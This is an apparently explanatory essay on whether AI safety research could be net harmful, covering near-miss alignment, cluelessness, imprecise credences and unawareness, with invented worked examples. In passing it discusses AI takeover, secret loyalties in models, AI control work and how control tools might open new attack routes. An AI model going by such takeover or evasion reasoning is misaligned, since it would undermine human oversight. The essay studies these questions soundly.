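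If an AI takeover would leave the universe empty, someone who gives no weight to happiness has little to gain from a good future, so any chance of a near miss counts against the project. But a takeover may cause suffering too. If it causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 10 and a good future causes none, t is −9 and the break-even share is 10 percent. Tomasik mentions that a paperclip maximizer might simulate minds in agony because the results are useful to it. A nearly aligned system might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony, or might misunderstand consciousness and create fewer conscious minds. He therefore has no firm opinion on whether near misses are the most dangerous outcome.

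The danger also depends on how much alignment research people have already done. The risk of a near miss is greatest somewhere between no research and perfect research. With no research, an AI system isn't aimed at human values, so it can't narrowly miss them, and with perfect research it doesn't miss at all. The table gives an invented example in which an AI takeover leaves no minds behind. The example starts after researchers have done a little work, so there is already a small risk of a near miss.

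| Research done | AI takeover | Near miss | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Some | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Much more | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The first round of further research cuts the risk of takeover by 30 percentage points but raises the risk of a near miss by 12. Near misses therefore replace 40 percent of the takeover risk removed, and the research does harm if t is below −1.5. The second round reduces both risks. Someone who thinks t is −3 expects to lose 18 points of value from the first round alone but to gain 18 from both together, so they should support the research only if they expect the second round to follow.

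### Research on whether to align AI to human values

The forum post *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021) asks how people weigh near misses against the benefits of safety work. Work that prevents extinction may preserve futures with a great deal of suffering, while an AI system that kills everyone might leave no one to suffer.

A researcher who posts as steve2152 compared the problem to throwing a dart. The bullseye is a future people want, and some other parts of the board have very negative scores. Missing the board, for example by building a paperclip maximizer, scores zero because such an AI would probably not care whether other minds exist. If people would otherwise miss the board, improving their aim could be dangerous. But steve2152 expected them to hit it anyway, because every developer wants an AI system to do roughly what they ask, and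 obvious methods will achieve that. Better aim would then mostly move probability from the bad parts of the board to the bullseye. In the formula, the project would lower the probability of the feared outcome, so it would do good however bad that outcome is.

MichaelStJules wasn't convinced, because even among systems that hit the board, one closer to human values might be more interested in creating conscious beings, and more of those beings could suffer. Steve2152 admitted that the prediction about hitting the board depends on how people build powerful AI. Under some designs, a system could end up with almost random goals despite reasonable efforts to prevent it.

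The more useful reply was that safety research can include asking whether to align AI to human values at all. Researchers might conclude that giving an AI system a complete description of those values is too likely to backfire, and recommend a system that does limited tasks instead. Another commenter cited the principle of separation from hyperexistential risk, which favors designs that would be hard to turn into something that causes outcomes worse than extinction. One such design is a system that never learns a complete description of human values, and so can't pursue their exact opposite.

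MichaelStJules agreed that the distinction was important but doubted that it would hold in practice. People who ignore the warnings can still use research on how AI systems can learn human values, and experts may never agree on when to stop. This is a good objection to publishing methods for teaching AI the full range of human values, but a weak one to studying how a sign error would affect a system. A sign error had already affected OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Steve2152 thought most technical safety work carried little such risk, while MichaelStJules thought most of it involved real tradeoffs and wanted to check this using explicit models with sensitivity analysis.

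A third commenter argued for a long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe enough to think carefully before making irreversible choices. Preventing extinction makes such a period more likely, and people might use it to find and avoid unnoticed causes of suffering. Someone who accepts this should lower s, because fewer of the futures in which humanity survives would turn out badly. But a dictator could prevent the reflection, and a nearly aligned superintelligence might leave no time for it, so it helps only in futures where neither has already taken control.

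### Work that targets the feared outcome

People who fear these outcomes can also work on them directly. Forethought recommends that companies check their models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and give several independent groups access to the most capable systems. It thinks such measures could make the risk very low, although a powerful leader might remove some of them. Karnofsky suggests that even a company's chief executive should need others' approval to retrain its models. He has no plan that would bring the risk of power grabs below 1 percent. He also warns against training AI systems to sabotage users they suspect, because false alarms would be disastrous.

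Some of this is alignment research too, since looking for a secret loyalty is much like looking for any other hidden goal. Tomasik thinks research on avoiding near misses is probably a better use of effort than increasing or decreasing alignment research in general.

Suppose humans keep control in 80 percent of futures, and a tenth of those are the feared kind. An alignment project would move 10 percentage points from AI takeover to human control, with a tenth of that going to the feared outcome. Work targeted at the feared outcome would instead halve its share of human-controlled futures, moving 4 points from the feared outcome to a good future.

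| Value of the feared outcome (t) | Gain from the alignment project | Gain from targeted work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 9 | 4 |
| −1 | 8 | 8 |
| −4 | 5 | 20 |
| −9 | 0 | 40 |

Someone who thinks t is −4 should prefer the targeted work by a wide margin, even though the alignment project is still well above its break-even point. The targeted work does good at every value of t in the table. It also makes the alignment project safer, because once the proportion of feared futures falls to 5 percent, the project does harm only if t is below −19.

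## When the credence is a range and not a number

A person can understand all the arguments about lost weeks, early deployment and dictators and still not know whether their credence in a threat model should be 30 percent or 60 percent. The invented project with B = 100 and H = 96 breaks even at 49 percent, so it has an expected loss of 37.2 at 30 percent and an expected gain of 21.6 at 60 percent. Some philosophers think this person should choose the best single number they can and act on it. Others think the evidence supports only the range. If they are right, the project has no single expected value, and the person needs another rule for deciding.

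### Simple and complex cluelessness

Nobody can foresee most of the consequences of an action. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. A delay of a few seconds affects whom other people meet and when couples conceive, which changes which children are born. Everything those children and their descendants do is then partly a result of the help. These effects don't fade with time, and they probably don't cancel out, because the size of the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to grow with the square root of their number. Helping therefore has close to an even chance of making history worse overall.

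Greaves argues that this is no reason to hesitate. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. In cases like this, called simple cluelessness, the two stories deserve the same credence, so they cancel out when we compare expected values, and the benefit to the woman decides the matter.

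Greaves's argument needs some form of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. If all you know about a book is that its cover has one color, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives a probability of one half that it is red, while a list of ten colors gives one tenth. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be true, since statistical reasoning in medicine depends on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

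We face complex cluelessness about two actions when we have reasons to think that one's unforeseeable effects tend to be substantially better than the other's, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Preventing children's deaths changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't use the principle of indifference to cancel them out.

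Alignment research can meet all three conditions. A project may stop an AI system from seizing power, but it may also persuade a developer to deploy too early. Evidence about how training shapes a system's goals is not symmetric with evidence about how company leaders judge risk.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues for the more radical conclusion that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity saves a young child's life for about $4,500. But even a tiny change in the chance of human extinction could outweigh both effects, and nobody knows which donation makes extinction more likely. Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at preventing extinction, including work on AI, avoids this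 problem, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its aims.

A critic in the forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* asked why uncertainty about bed nets should bear on uncertainty about an AI research institute. This is a fair limit on the argument, because whether someone is clueless about an alignment project depends on the reasons for and against that project, and some projects may have no serious case against them.

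### Expected value over a range

An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the probabilities for threat model A range from 0.3 to 0.6. The project's expected value is 196p − 96, where p is the probability of A, so it ranges from −37.2 to +21.6.

This is different from thinking that going ahead and declining are equally good, because then any small improvement to the project would settle the choice. Suppose the researchers add 5 to the project's value whichever threat model is right. Someone who valued it at zero now values it at 5 and should go ahead. For the person with the range, the expected values now run from −32.2 to +26.6. The break-even credence has fallen from 49 to 46 percent, which is still inside the range, so the committee still disagrees. The improvement would have to be worth more than 37.2 for every member to favor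 the project.

The improved project is better than the original at every credence, yet neither version is better or worse than doing nothing. This is possible because a person who cannot compare two options isn't indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent should prefer an improved version of either option to the other, which is why one participant in a forum debate about cluelessness said the pattern sounded wrong. Defenders of imprecise credences think that someone who really doesn't know is unable to compare the options.

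### Rules that permit several options

The maximality rule permits any option unless some alternative beats it at every credence in the set. (Greaves calls this the liberal criterion, but Mogensen uses "liberal" for a stricter rule.) With a range of 0.3 to 0.6, it permits either going ahead or declining. Mogensen claims only that the rule is too plausible to rule out. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require a preference that the evidence doesn't support.

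A rule that merely permits both options gives the funder no guidance. Greaves adds that it doesn't explain why the choice is uncomfortable. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves because it can't choose between two equally good options, but most people would pick one and feel fine. If both options are merely permissible, a funder choosing whether to back a project that might raise the risk of extinction should feel fine too.

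Maximality has another drawback when there are three options. Suppose a rival project gains 100 if A is wrong and loses 96 if A is right, so its expected value is 100 − 196p. The funder can afford only one project. The original is worth doing at any credence above 0.49 and the rival at any credence below 0.51, so doing nothing is never the best option. But neither project beats doing nothing at every credence from 0.3 to 0.6, so maximality still permits doing nothing. Mogensen's liberal rule fixes this by permitting an option only if it is best at some credence in the set.

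Under either rule, a funder who makes a series of choices may give up a certain gain. Suppose the funder can afford both projects but has to decide on them one after the other. Whichever threat model is right, one project gains 100 and the other loses 96, so together they are worth 4. Yet the funder may decline both. Mogensen takes this kind of problem from the philosopher Adam Elga, who thinks credences should be precise. To call the funder irrational, a defender of either rule has to say that a series of choices can be irrational even when each choice in it is rational.

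Mogensen still sees a reason to prefer maximality to the liberal rule. In one example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow." No single probability makes both preferences correct, because the first requires expecting fewer than 30 black balls and the second fewer than 30 yellow ones, but there are 60 in all. People with these preferences favor bets with known odds. Maximality allows them to do so, but Mogensen argues that the liberal rule does not.

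### Judging by the worst case, and other rules

The gamma-maxmin rule scores each option by the lowest expected value that any credence in the set gives it, and chooses the option with the highest score. The invented project scores −37.2 and doing nothing scores zero, so the funder should decline. If the two projects are offered in sequence, a funder who follows the rule and thinks ahead will accept both, because she can see that accepting the first will make it right to accept the second, for a certain gain of 4.

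The rule is extremely pessimistic. If the range were 48 to 99 percent, the expected values would run from −1.9 to +98, and the rule would still reject the project. Mogensen accepts that a rational person may be this pessimistic but thinks rationality can't require it. The rule can also require people to pay to avoid free information. In some cases, a person following it doesn't prefer an option now even though they know they will prefer it whatever they learn next.

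The verdict depends on whether we measure the project's effect or the overall state of the world, as it does with the risk-averse weightings that Rethink Priorities studied. Take the earlier project with B = 10 and H = 5, which adds 2 points of risk at a credence of 20 percent and removes 2.5 at 50 percent. If we measure the project's effect, the worst case is the 2 added points, so the funder should decline. But suppose we measure overall risk, which is between 12 and 15 percent without the project and between 12.5 and 14 percent with it. The worst case is then 1 point lower with the project, so the funder should go ahead. Setting the value of doing nothing to zero therefore assumes that the project should be judged by the difference it makes, and anyone applying the rule this way needs to defend that assumption.

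Greaves considers two further rules. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better at any credence in the set, so it forbids both going ahead and declining. The funder does wrong either way and has no reason to think one choice is worse than the other. On the supervaluational rule, one of the two options is wrong, but it is indeterminate which. Greaves thinks this rule best captures the discomfort people feel, though it doesn't help them choose.

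A newer proposal, *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025), could let people disregard highly speculative effects and act on nearer ones. It could support buying bed nets, but it gives less support to an alignment project, whose intended benefit is itself speculative. It also has other problems, including that it may rank options in a circle. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) instead proposes that people can rationally rely on simple decision procedures even when they are clueless about long-run effects. This leaves open which procedure a funder should use for projects that might backfire.

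### The orthodox Bayesian reply

An orthodox Bayesian thinks a rational person has a precise credence in every claim that matters to a decision. On this view, a funder with the range of 0.3 to 0.6 hasn't finished working out their credence. The funder will either support the project or not, and refusing to choose has the same result as declining. They should therefore average the credences in the range, weighting each by how plausible it is.

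Only the average credence matters, because the expected value is linear in p, so each extra percentage point of credence adds 1.96. Suppose the funder gives equal weight to 0.3 and 0.6. The average of the two expected values is (−37.2 + 21.6)/2, or −7.8, which is also the expected value at the average credence, 0.45. A funder who gave equal weight to 0.44 and 0.46 would get the same answer, so the width of the range doesn't affect the decision.

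(This shortcut fails if B or H varies along with p. The funder should then average the expected values themselves, instead of averaging each input first.)

Averaging the range into a single credence avoids most of the trouble that the other rules cause. Adding 5 to the project's value raises it from −7.8 to −2.8, so the funder still declines, but adding 8 would make it positive. A funder with a credence of 0.45 would not turn down both projects when they are offered in sequence, because the rival project is worth 11.8 to them.

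| Range of credence | Expected value | Maximality | Worst-case rule | Average at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 48% | −37.2 to −1.9 | Decline | Decline | Decline (−19.6) |
| 30% to 60% | −37.2 to +21.6 | Either | Decline | Decline (−7.8) |
| 48% to 90% | −1.9 to +80.4 | Either | Decline | Go ahead (+39.2) |
| 50% to 60% | +2.0 to +21.6 | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead (+11.8) |

The Bayesian case is most persuasive in the third row, where almost every credence in the range favors the project, many by a wide margin, and a few at the bottom are slightly against it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, objects that maximality lets a single credence block a comparison that all the others support. He thinks people nearly always have some sense of which credences are more plausible, and that ignoring this information makes their decisions worse.

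Mogensen calls the orthodox answer the "Naïve Response" because he thinks a precise number badly understates how uncertain we are. Greaves calls it the sceptic's response and says it may be correct. She also notes that everyday choices often meet her three conditions. People choose careers and decide whether to have children, and governments go to war, with good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept that such decisions take some judgment, and this doesn't especially bother them. So either it shouldn't especially bother funders, or her conditions don't capture what troubles them.

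Lewis offers some evidence from forecasting. In December 2017 he estimated a 10 percent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, though he knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved. Someone whose range included 50 percent could not have said whether to bet against a referendum at even odds, while Lewis would have taken that bet and won. His average score over many questions was about 0.23, against 0.32 for the typical forecaster on the same questions, where lower is better.

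A commenter objected that answering 50 percent to everything would score 0.25, better than the typical forecaster. The commenter seems to have used the wrong scale. Lewis's 10 percent forecast scored 0.02, which is the sum of the squared errors for "yes" and "no." On that scale, always answering 50 percent scores 0.5, so both Lewis and the typical forecaster did much better than chance.

This is good evidence that quick guesses about messy political questions are informative, but much weaker evidence that guesses about threat models are. The referendum question had an answer within 13 months, and forecasters could tell roughly from history how often such referendums happen. Lewis admits that nobody can check judgments about the very long run in this way, but he thinks the difference is one of degree. If he is right, even slight skill is better than tossing a coin, but it may not be much better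 for this project, because the funder needs to know whether the right credence is above or below 49 percent.

### Why a precise average may be arbitrary

Averaging requires weights, and these can be as hard to choose as the original credence. Suppose one line of argument supports a credence of 0.3 and another supports 0.6. If w is the weight on the second, the average credence is 0.3 + 0.3w, and the project breaks even when w is 63 percent. A funder who can say only that w is between 50 and 70 percent gets expected values from −7.8 to +4, which is a narrower range than before but still leaves the sign uncertain.

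The funder could fall back on indifference, but the example of the book with the colored cover shows why that is unreliable. If the possibilities are "A is right" and "A is wrong", indifference gives A a credence of one half and the project an expected value of +2. If they are "A is right" and "one of two rivals is right", with each rival counted separately, the credence is one third and the expected value is −30.7. Both divisions are natural, so the sign of the expected value depends on which one the funder thinks of first.

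A Bayesian can answer that a rough number is still better than none, and that people improve their numbers by comparing them with other judgments they trust. This is a reasonable way to decide, but it gives the funder less reason to expect others to accept the result, since someone equally careful could have chosen 47 percent instead of 50 and reached the opposite conclusion.

But ranges have arbitrary edges too. If the top of the funder's range is 48 percent, maximality forbids the project, and if it is 50 percent, maximality permits it. Lewis points out that nobody can find the edge by introspection. Mogensen admits that he can't prove a rational person's credences must be spread widely enough for his conclusion, and says his argument rests largely on intuition. The verdict on a range depends entirely on its most extreme members, whereas a precise average is sensitive to the same small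 changes only when it is close to the break-even point.

### Fragile credences

Lewis agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that people shouldn't just assign a number and move on, but he thinks the mistake is to stop investigating. A credence is fragile if the person expects further thought or evidence to change it, and resilient if they don't. One person might have a credence of 50 percent that a fair coin will land heads, and another might have the same credence in a threat model they first heard of an hour ago. They should make the same decision if they have to decide immediately, but if they have more time, only the second person has a reason to spend it investigating.

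This gives Lewis another way to draw Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases. In simple cases our uncertainty is resilient. For example, we can't learn how to walk home so as to prevent hurricanes, however much we study the question, so we can ignore it. In complex cases our credences are fragile and the stakes are high, so the question deserves work. Lewis thinks people concerned with the long-run future have spent too much effort refining estimates of small, measurable effects and too little on large ones that are hard to study.

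This is sound advice for the invented project. A study equally likely to move the credence from 0.5 to 0.4 or to 0.6 was worth 8.8, more than four times the value of going ahead at once. It also explains the discomfort without appealing to imprecise credences. The funder is uneasy because they are about to base an important decision on a belief they could easily improve.

### If investigation does not narrow the range

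Lewis's advice depends on investigation being productive. Evidence that is twice as likely if A is right as if A is wrong doubles the odds on A. For someone whose credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, this moves the range to 0.46 to 0.75, which still includes the break-even point of 0.49. To bring the whole range above that point, the evidence has to be at least 2.24 times as likely if A is right. To bring it below, the evidence has to be at least 1.56 times as likely if A is wrong. Two or three moderately good studies with independent results could provide that much evidence.

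New evidence may not narrow the range if people disagree about what it means. Suppose some committee members think the result of a study of today's AI systems is four times as likely if A is right as if A is wrong, while others think today's systems reveal nothing about future ones. The second group won't change its credences. If the lowest credence in the range is 0.3 and belongs to someone in that group, the bottom of the range will stay at 0.3 however many such studies appear.

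Lewis treats this as an objection to imprecise credences. In the standard example, a person knows nothing about a coin's bias and allows every probability of heads between zero and one. However many times the coin lands heads, the range still includes a distribution that favored tails so strongly at the start that it still makes tails more likely. A person with a single precise distribution would have learned from the tosses. The objection is strong against a range that includes every such distribution, but weaker if there is a good reason to include those that respond slowly to evidence. Doubting that today's systems are a guide to much more powerful ones is a serious position.

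Investigation can also widen a range. MichaelStJules, who asked on a forum whether AI safety work might increase suffering, said he was glad to have learned about sign errors in an AI system's goals. But a main effect of learning about such risks was that he became more clueless about almost every intervention. A Bayesian would say that precise credences must already have allowed for such surprises, but that doesn't help someone who had none to begin with. Possibilities nobody has yet conceived of make the problem worse.

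In the same discussion he quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who reported that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive." Muehlhauser had therefore ended up funding almost entirely indirect work, such as building knowledge and training people. He had looked closely at many projects, so his remark is some evidence that close investigation doesn't always settle whether a project is net-positive or net-negative. It is weaker evidence about alignment research because, as steve2152 pointed out, Muehlhauser worked mostly on AI governance. It also doesn't give an expected value, which depends on the size of the benefit and the harm as well as their likelihood.

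The explicit models that MichaelStJules asked for can help with part of this. His test was whether a reasonable person could disagree about the sign after working through a tradeoff in detail. The calculation for the invented project can't settle whether 0.3 or 0.6 is closer to the truth, but it shows that the disagreement matters only if the credences fall on opposite sides of 49 percent.

Steve2152 thought MichaelStJules was too quick to declare himself clueless, arguing that a firefighter doesn't stop to wonder whether wetting a wall might have some terrible effect. On this view, only a specific and compelling story of harm should count against a specific and compelling benefit, which is close to what Greaves's conditions require. They eventually agreed that some publications help on some plausible views and do no harm on any, while others help on some views and do harm on others. They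 still disagreed about how much technical safety work belongs in each group.

Investigation may also take too long to be useful. Phil Trammell, whose work influenced Lewis's essay, describes a period of thought during which guesses are no better than chance, and which may last a fraction of a second or thousands of years. Lewis believes forecasting shows that this period is usually short. If a question turned out to be hopeless, he would treat it as simple cluelessness and be roughly indifferent. The disagreement is then about the small improvement again. An extra 5 should decide the matter if the funder is indifferent, but not if the range is the right description of their belief.

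The funder can also change the project. Steve2152 suggested looking for ways to modify a publication that remove the danger and keep the benefit. If leaving out one dangerous method cut H from 96 to 40 without reducing B, the expected value would range from +2 at a credence of 0.3 to +44 at 0.6, so every committee member would favor the project. MichaelStJules was looking for portfolios of projects that hedge against each other. The original project and its rival are an extreme example, since each could do net good or net harm alone, but together they gain 4 whichever threat model is right.

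## Considerations the model leaves out

A funder whose credence in threat model A ranges from 30 to 60 percent has at least identified A, but the project's largest effect may come from something the model omits. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want companies to build superintelligence as fast as possible to prevent pandemics and wars. Even if they estimated those benefits very well, the plan could be a disaster.

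*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) calls this problem unawareness and describes two forms of it. Some possibilities have never occurred to us, and others have occurred to us only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1 percent of the reachable universe. We can't say how much weight each version deserves.

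He concludes that people who care equally about everyone, however distant in space or time, have no good grounds for thinking any project better than another, or better than doing nothing. He doesn't claim that the unknown effects are bad on balance. In his June 2026 summary of the argument, he adds that people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

### How an omission differs from an uncertain input

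Let U be the combined expected effect of everything the model leaves out. The full value of a project is then

value = pB − (1 − p)H + U

An ordinary break-even calculation implicitly sets U to zero, and varying p, B and H, however widely, doesn't change that. The invented project with B = 100, H = 96 and p = 0.5 is worth 2, so a U of −3 would make its value negative even if all three inputs were exactly right. A U of −10 would raise the break-even credence from 49 to 54 percent, and a U of +10 would lower it to 44 percent.

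Someone unsure about H can describe what a harm of 50 or 150 would consist of and look for evidence about it, but nobody can do that for U. A modeler could still add U with a very wide range, say −100 to +100, but the average result would depend on the range's midpoint. The project is still worth 2 on average if the midpoint is zero, but −3 if it is −5. The modeler has no obvious reason to prefer either midpoint.

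DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't expect the missing considerations to cancel out just because we don't know which way they point, since we do have some information about them and it doesn't balance neatly. Suppose you favor campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, and then realize that the campaign could help misaligned AI systems win public sympathy and take over. Finding one unexpected danger should probably change your view of how many others there are, but it is unclear by how much.

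The considerations people find are also not a random sample. People who like to take action may notice more benefits, while cautious people may notice more dangers. Friends, reading and personal interests also influence what people notice. Suppose researchers know of six considerations in favor of a project and three against, all of equal weight. The table shows what they have missed if they are better at finding one kind than the other.

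| Share of favorable considerations already found | Share of unfavorable ones already found | Balance of the missing considerations | Balance of all considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | −8 | −5 |
| 50% | 50% | +3 | +6 |
| 20% | 60% | +22 | +25 |

In the first row, there are 10 favorable considerations in total and 15 unfavorable ones, so the project is bad even though the known considerations favor it two to one. The sign reverses when researchers are more than twice as good at finding favorable considerations as unfavorable ones. The same test applies to the invented project, whose benefit term is 50 and whose harm term is 48. If researchers are even 5 percent better at finding benefits than harms, the full balance is negative. If the terms were 50 and 5, researchers would have to be more than ten times as good at finding benefits as harms for the balance to be negative. Unawareness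 is therefore much more serious when the known benefit and harm nearly cancel.

Dividing the future into finer categories is of limited help. The categories "alignment succeeds" and "alignment fails" cover every possibility, but someone still has to put a value on each. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, each containing many different futures that nobody has described.

DiGiovanni illustrates this with AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. He thinks such work could fail to have the intended effect, for example by making companies complacent. It could also prevent an AI takeover, but the human future that follows may be no better. He guesses that the work could change the chance that a rogue AI determines the long-term future by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, and the chance that benevolent humans determine it by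 −0.5 to +1 points.

He says he made these numbers up, and that this is the point, because we have no grounds for narrower ranges. But ranges that include zero make an unclear sign almost inevitable. Someone with good reason to think control work lowers the risk of takeover can reject the first range, and would then have to argue mainly about which future is better.

### Has a new consideration ever reversed a confident estimate?

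DiGiovanni took questions about the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026. The thread, *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), accompanied a competition for critiques of his view.

One participant asked for the clearest example of a sign flip, in which new information moves people from a narrow range of estimates on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. DiGiovanni tentatively suggested the small animal replacement problem. Persuading people to eat less beef may lead them to eat more chicken, and it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. He guessed that many people concerned about animals used to think reducing beef consumption was clearly good and now think it is clearly bad.

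He had no equally clear example about the far future. He explained that people who work on it already give wide ranges, so narrow estimates that could flip are rare. He also thought the participant's standard was too high. If a new consideration moves the center of a wide range from positive to negative, that is some evidence that the first verdict was fragile.

The participant replied that these were cases of misjudging a known risk. Brian Tomasik had written about small animal replacement in 2007. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology, and by 2015 someone was citing it as a reason to think a leading AI safety institute did net harm. The participant also thought that conversations at effective altruism conferences were now mostly more precise versions of those from 2016, and that they would probably have changed more if people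 were regularly discovering important new considerations.

DiGiovanni answered that people had known about such risks only in outline, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't understood exactly how the harm would happen. He therefore still counts these cases as evidence for his view. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the distinction between unawareness and ordinary error. A modeler who has listed a risk but underestimated it has made a mistake about H, which a sensitivity analysis can catch. Christiano and Habryka, for instance, both knew that RLHF might speed up AI but disagreed about how much.

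Another participant thought effective altruism was too young to provide good examples, and suggested gunpowder instead. People seeking immortality helped develop it, and they couldn't have imagined modern war. The first participant doubted that historical effects last as well as such stories suggest, but agreed that a lack of examples so far doesn't rule out future sign flips.

Someone posted the most technical challenge on behalf of the AI model Claude. Suppose an urn contains coins with one black side and one grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey there is another equally biased towards black. If you draw a coin and toss it, your credence in grey should be exactly one half, even though you know nothing about that coin's bias. Why not treat the missing considerations the same way?

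DiGiovanni agreed about the coin, but he thinks general facts, such as biases in how people search, can be a reason to doubt the symmetry even if we can't name a particular missing consideration. Someone then asked whether the resulting uncertainty should be limited by how much those biases could plausibly matter. This seems right, so the size of the bias is important. A twofold bias seems large for a field with many critics, while a 5 percent bias in one direction or the other is almost certain to exist.

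In *AMA*, another participant asked whether a better theory of social movements would solve the problem. DiGiovanni answered that enough information could solve it in principle, but the bar seems very high. Being good at forecasting the next few years may not make someone good at forecasting the far future.

### Schmied's list of ways to do harm

Listing more of the possibilities would partly remedy this. Schmied (2026) collected the ones he takes seriously in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*. The table groups them by mechanism.

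| Mechanism | How safety work could do harm |
|---|---|
| Faster AI | Research, training programs, funding and publicity speed up AI development |
| False confidence | Weak or misleading work makes AI companies look safer than they are |
| Politics | Bad laws, polarization, conflict between major powers, or power in too few or too many hands |
| Who takes control | Preventing an AI takeover makes a human takeover more likely, which may be worse |
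| Relations with AI systems | Attempts to control AI systems make them hostile, or harm systems whose welfare matters |
| The field itself | As the field grows and becomes more professional, people become less honest or think less carefully |

The political row may apply to technical researchers too. Schmied quotes Karnofsky, who thinks nearly anything that affects policy could turn out to be harmful, and that alignment research affects policy by changing how solvable the problem looks. Karnofsky also mentions harm on a very small scale, such as when a good researcher annoys one important person.

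The welfare of AI systems, for example, changes several inputs at once. If AI systems can be harmed in a morally important way, preventing human extinction may be less valuable, because other beings whose lives matter would survive. Controlling those systems could also do more damage. If this lowers B in the invented project by 10 percent and raises H by 10 percent, the project's value at a credence of 50 percent falls from 2 to −7.8.

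Schmied left out some other possibilities because he doubted they were major factors. One was that safety work slows down only the careful companies, which he thought less plausible now that Anthropic had taken the lead. Another was that stories about AI doom end up in training data and influence how AI systems behave. Readers added more, including neglect of other threats to humanity and violence by people who believe disaster is near. One reader pointed out that security software often gives attackers a new way in, and that tools for controlling AI could do the same.

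Schmied put the chance that AI safety work had been net positive so far at about 60 percent, but said he hadn't thought it through properly and could easily change his mind. He also noted that people had known about everything on his list for several years, though it seemed unlikely that they knew about everything that matters.

### What near-even odds say about expected value

Schmied begins with Karnofsky's remark, in an 80,000 Hours interview, that the odds of his work doing good were worse than 51 to 49 and nearer "50+ε%," where ε is a tiny positive number. Karnofsky expects people to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and thinks the more considerations they learn about, the closer the odds get to even. He still called AI safety a great cause and was excited to work in it.

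It is tempting to conclude that such work has an expected value of almost zero. Let q be the chance that it does good, G the average gain if it does, and L the average loss if it does harm. The expected value is

value = qG − (1 − q)L

The table uses a q of 50.1 percent.

| Gain if it does good (G) | Loss if it does harm (L) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | +25.2 |
| 100 | 100 | +0.2 |
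| 100 | 150 | −24.8 |

The expected value is close to zero only if the gain and the loss are about equally large. Even then, a small fraction of a huge number can be valuable. If the work would either save a million lives or cause a million deaths, a 50.1 percent chance of the good outcome gives an expected gain of 2,000 lives.

Near-even odds can also come from random later events. Suppose a project has a dependable effect of +2, and its unforeseeable consequences add a normally distributed random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The project then has a 50.8 percent chance of doing good overall. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the chance is 50.1 percent. The expected value is 2 in both cases, so the near-even odds give no reason to abandon the project. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and illustrates it with the example of helping an old woman cross the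 road.

Karnofsky's odds are more troubling than that because he also had identifiable dangers in mind, such as the wrong people taking control. Those dangers can lower the expected value itself. We can't calculate by how much, because he gave odds of doing good but no sizes for G and L.

### Setting aside the effects we are clueless about

Jesse Clifton stepped down in January 2025 as leader of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he explained that he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether such work reduces or increases expected suffering. The other researchers on the center's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

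In *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton and three colleagues then proposed making decisions by setting aside the effects we are clueless about and comparing options on the rest. For bed nets, that leaves only the protection from malaria.

Bracketing has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we set aside the people and other beings for whom we can't say which option is better, and add up the effects on the others. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups for which we can say which option is better overall. Unlike the top-down version, the bottom-up version can reject an option that is at least as good as the alternative in every possible situation and better in some, which is a serious flaw.

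Bracketing usually favors work with nearby benefits over alignment research. An AI takeover could also kill people alive today, including children protected by bed nets, but this supports an alignment project only if a funder can say that the project makes those people safer. If the funder's credence in threat model A ranges from 30 to 60 percent and the project breaks even at 49 percent, the project's effect on people alive today may be as unclear as its effect on future generations.

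DiGiovanni, who helped to develop bracketing, doubts it partly because the result may depend on how we group the effects. Suppose a donation saves 200 lives now, has a second effect that costs 1,000 lives, and has a third that could cost up to 1,000 lives or save up to 3,000. If we group the second and third effects, they range from −2,000 to +2,000, so we set them aside and donate because of the 200 lives. If we group the first two instead, we get a clear loss of 800 lives, set aside the third, and refuse. Grouping effects by who benefits limits the choice of groupings, but we still have to explain why that grouping is the right one.

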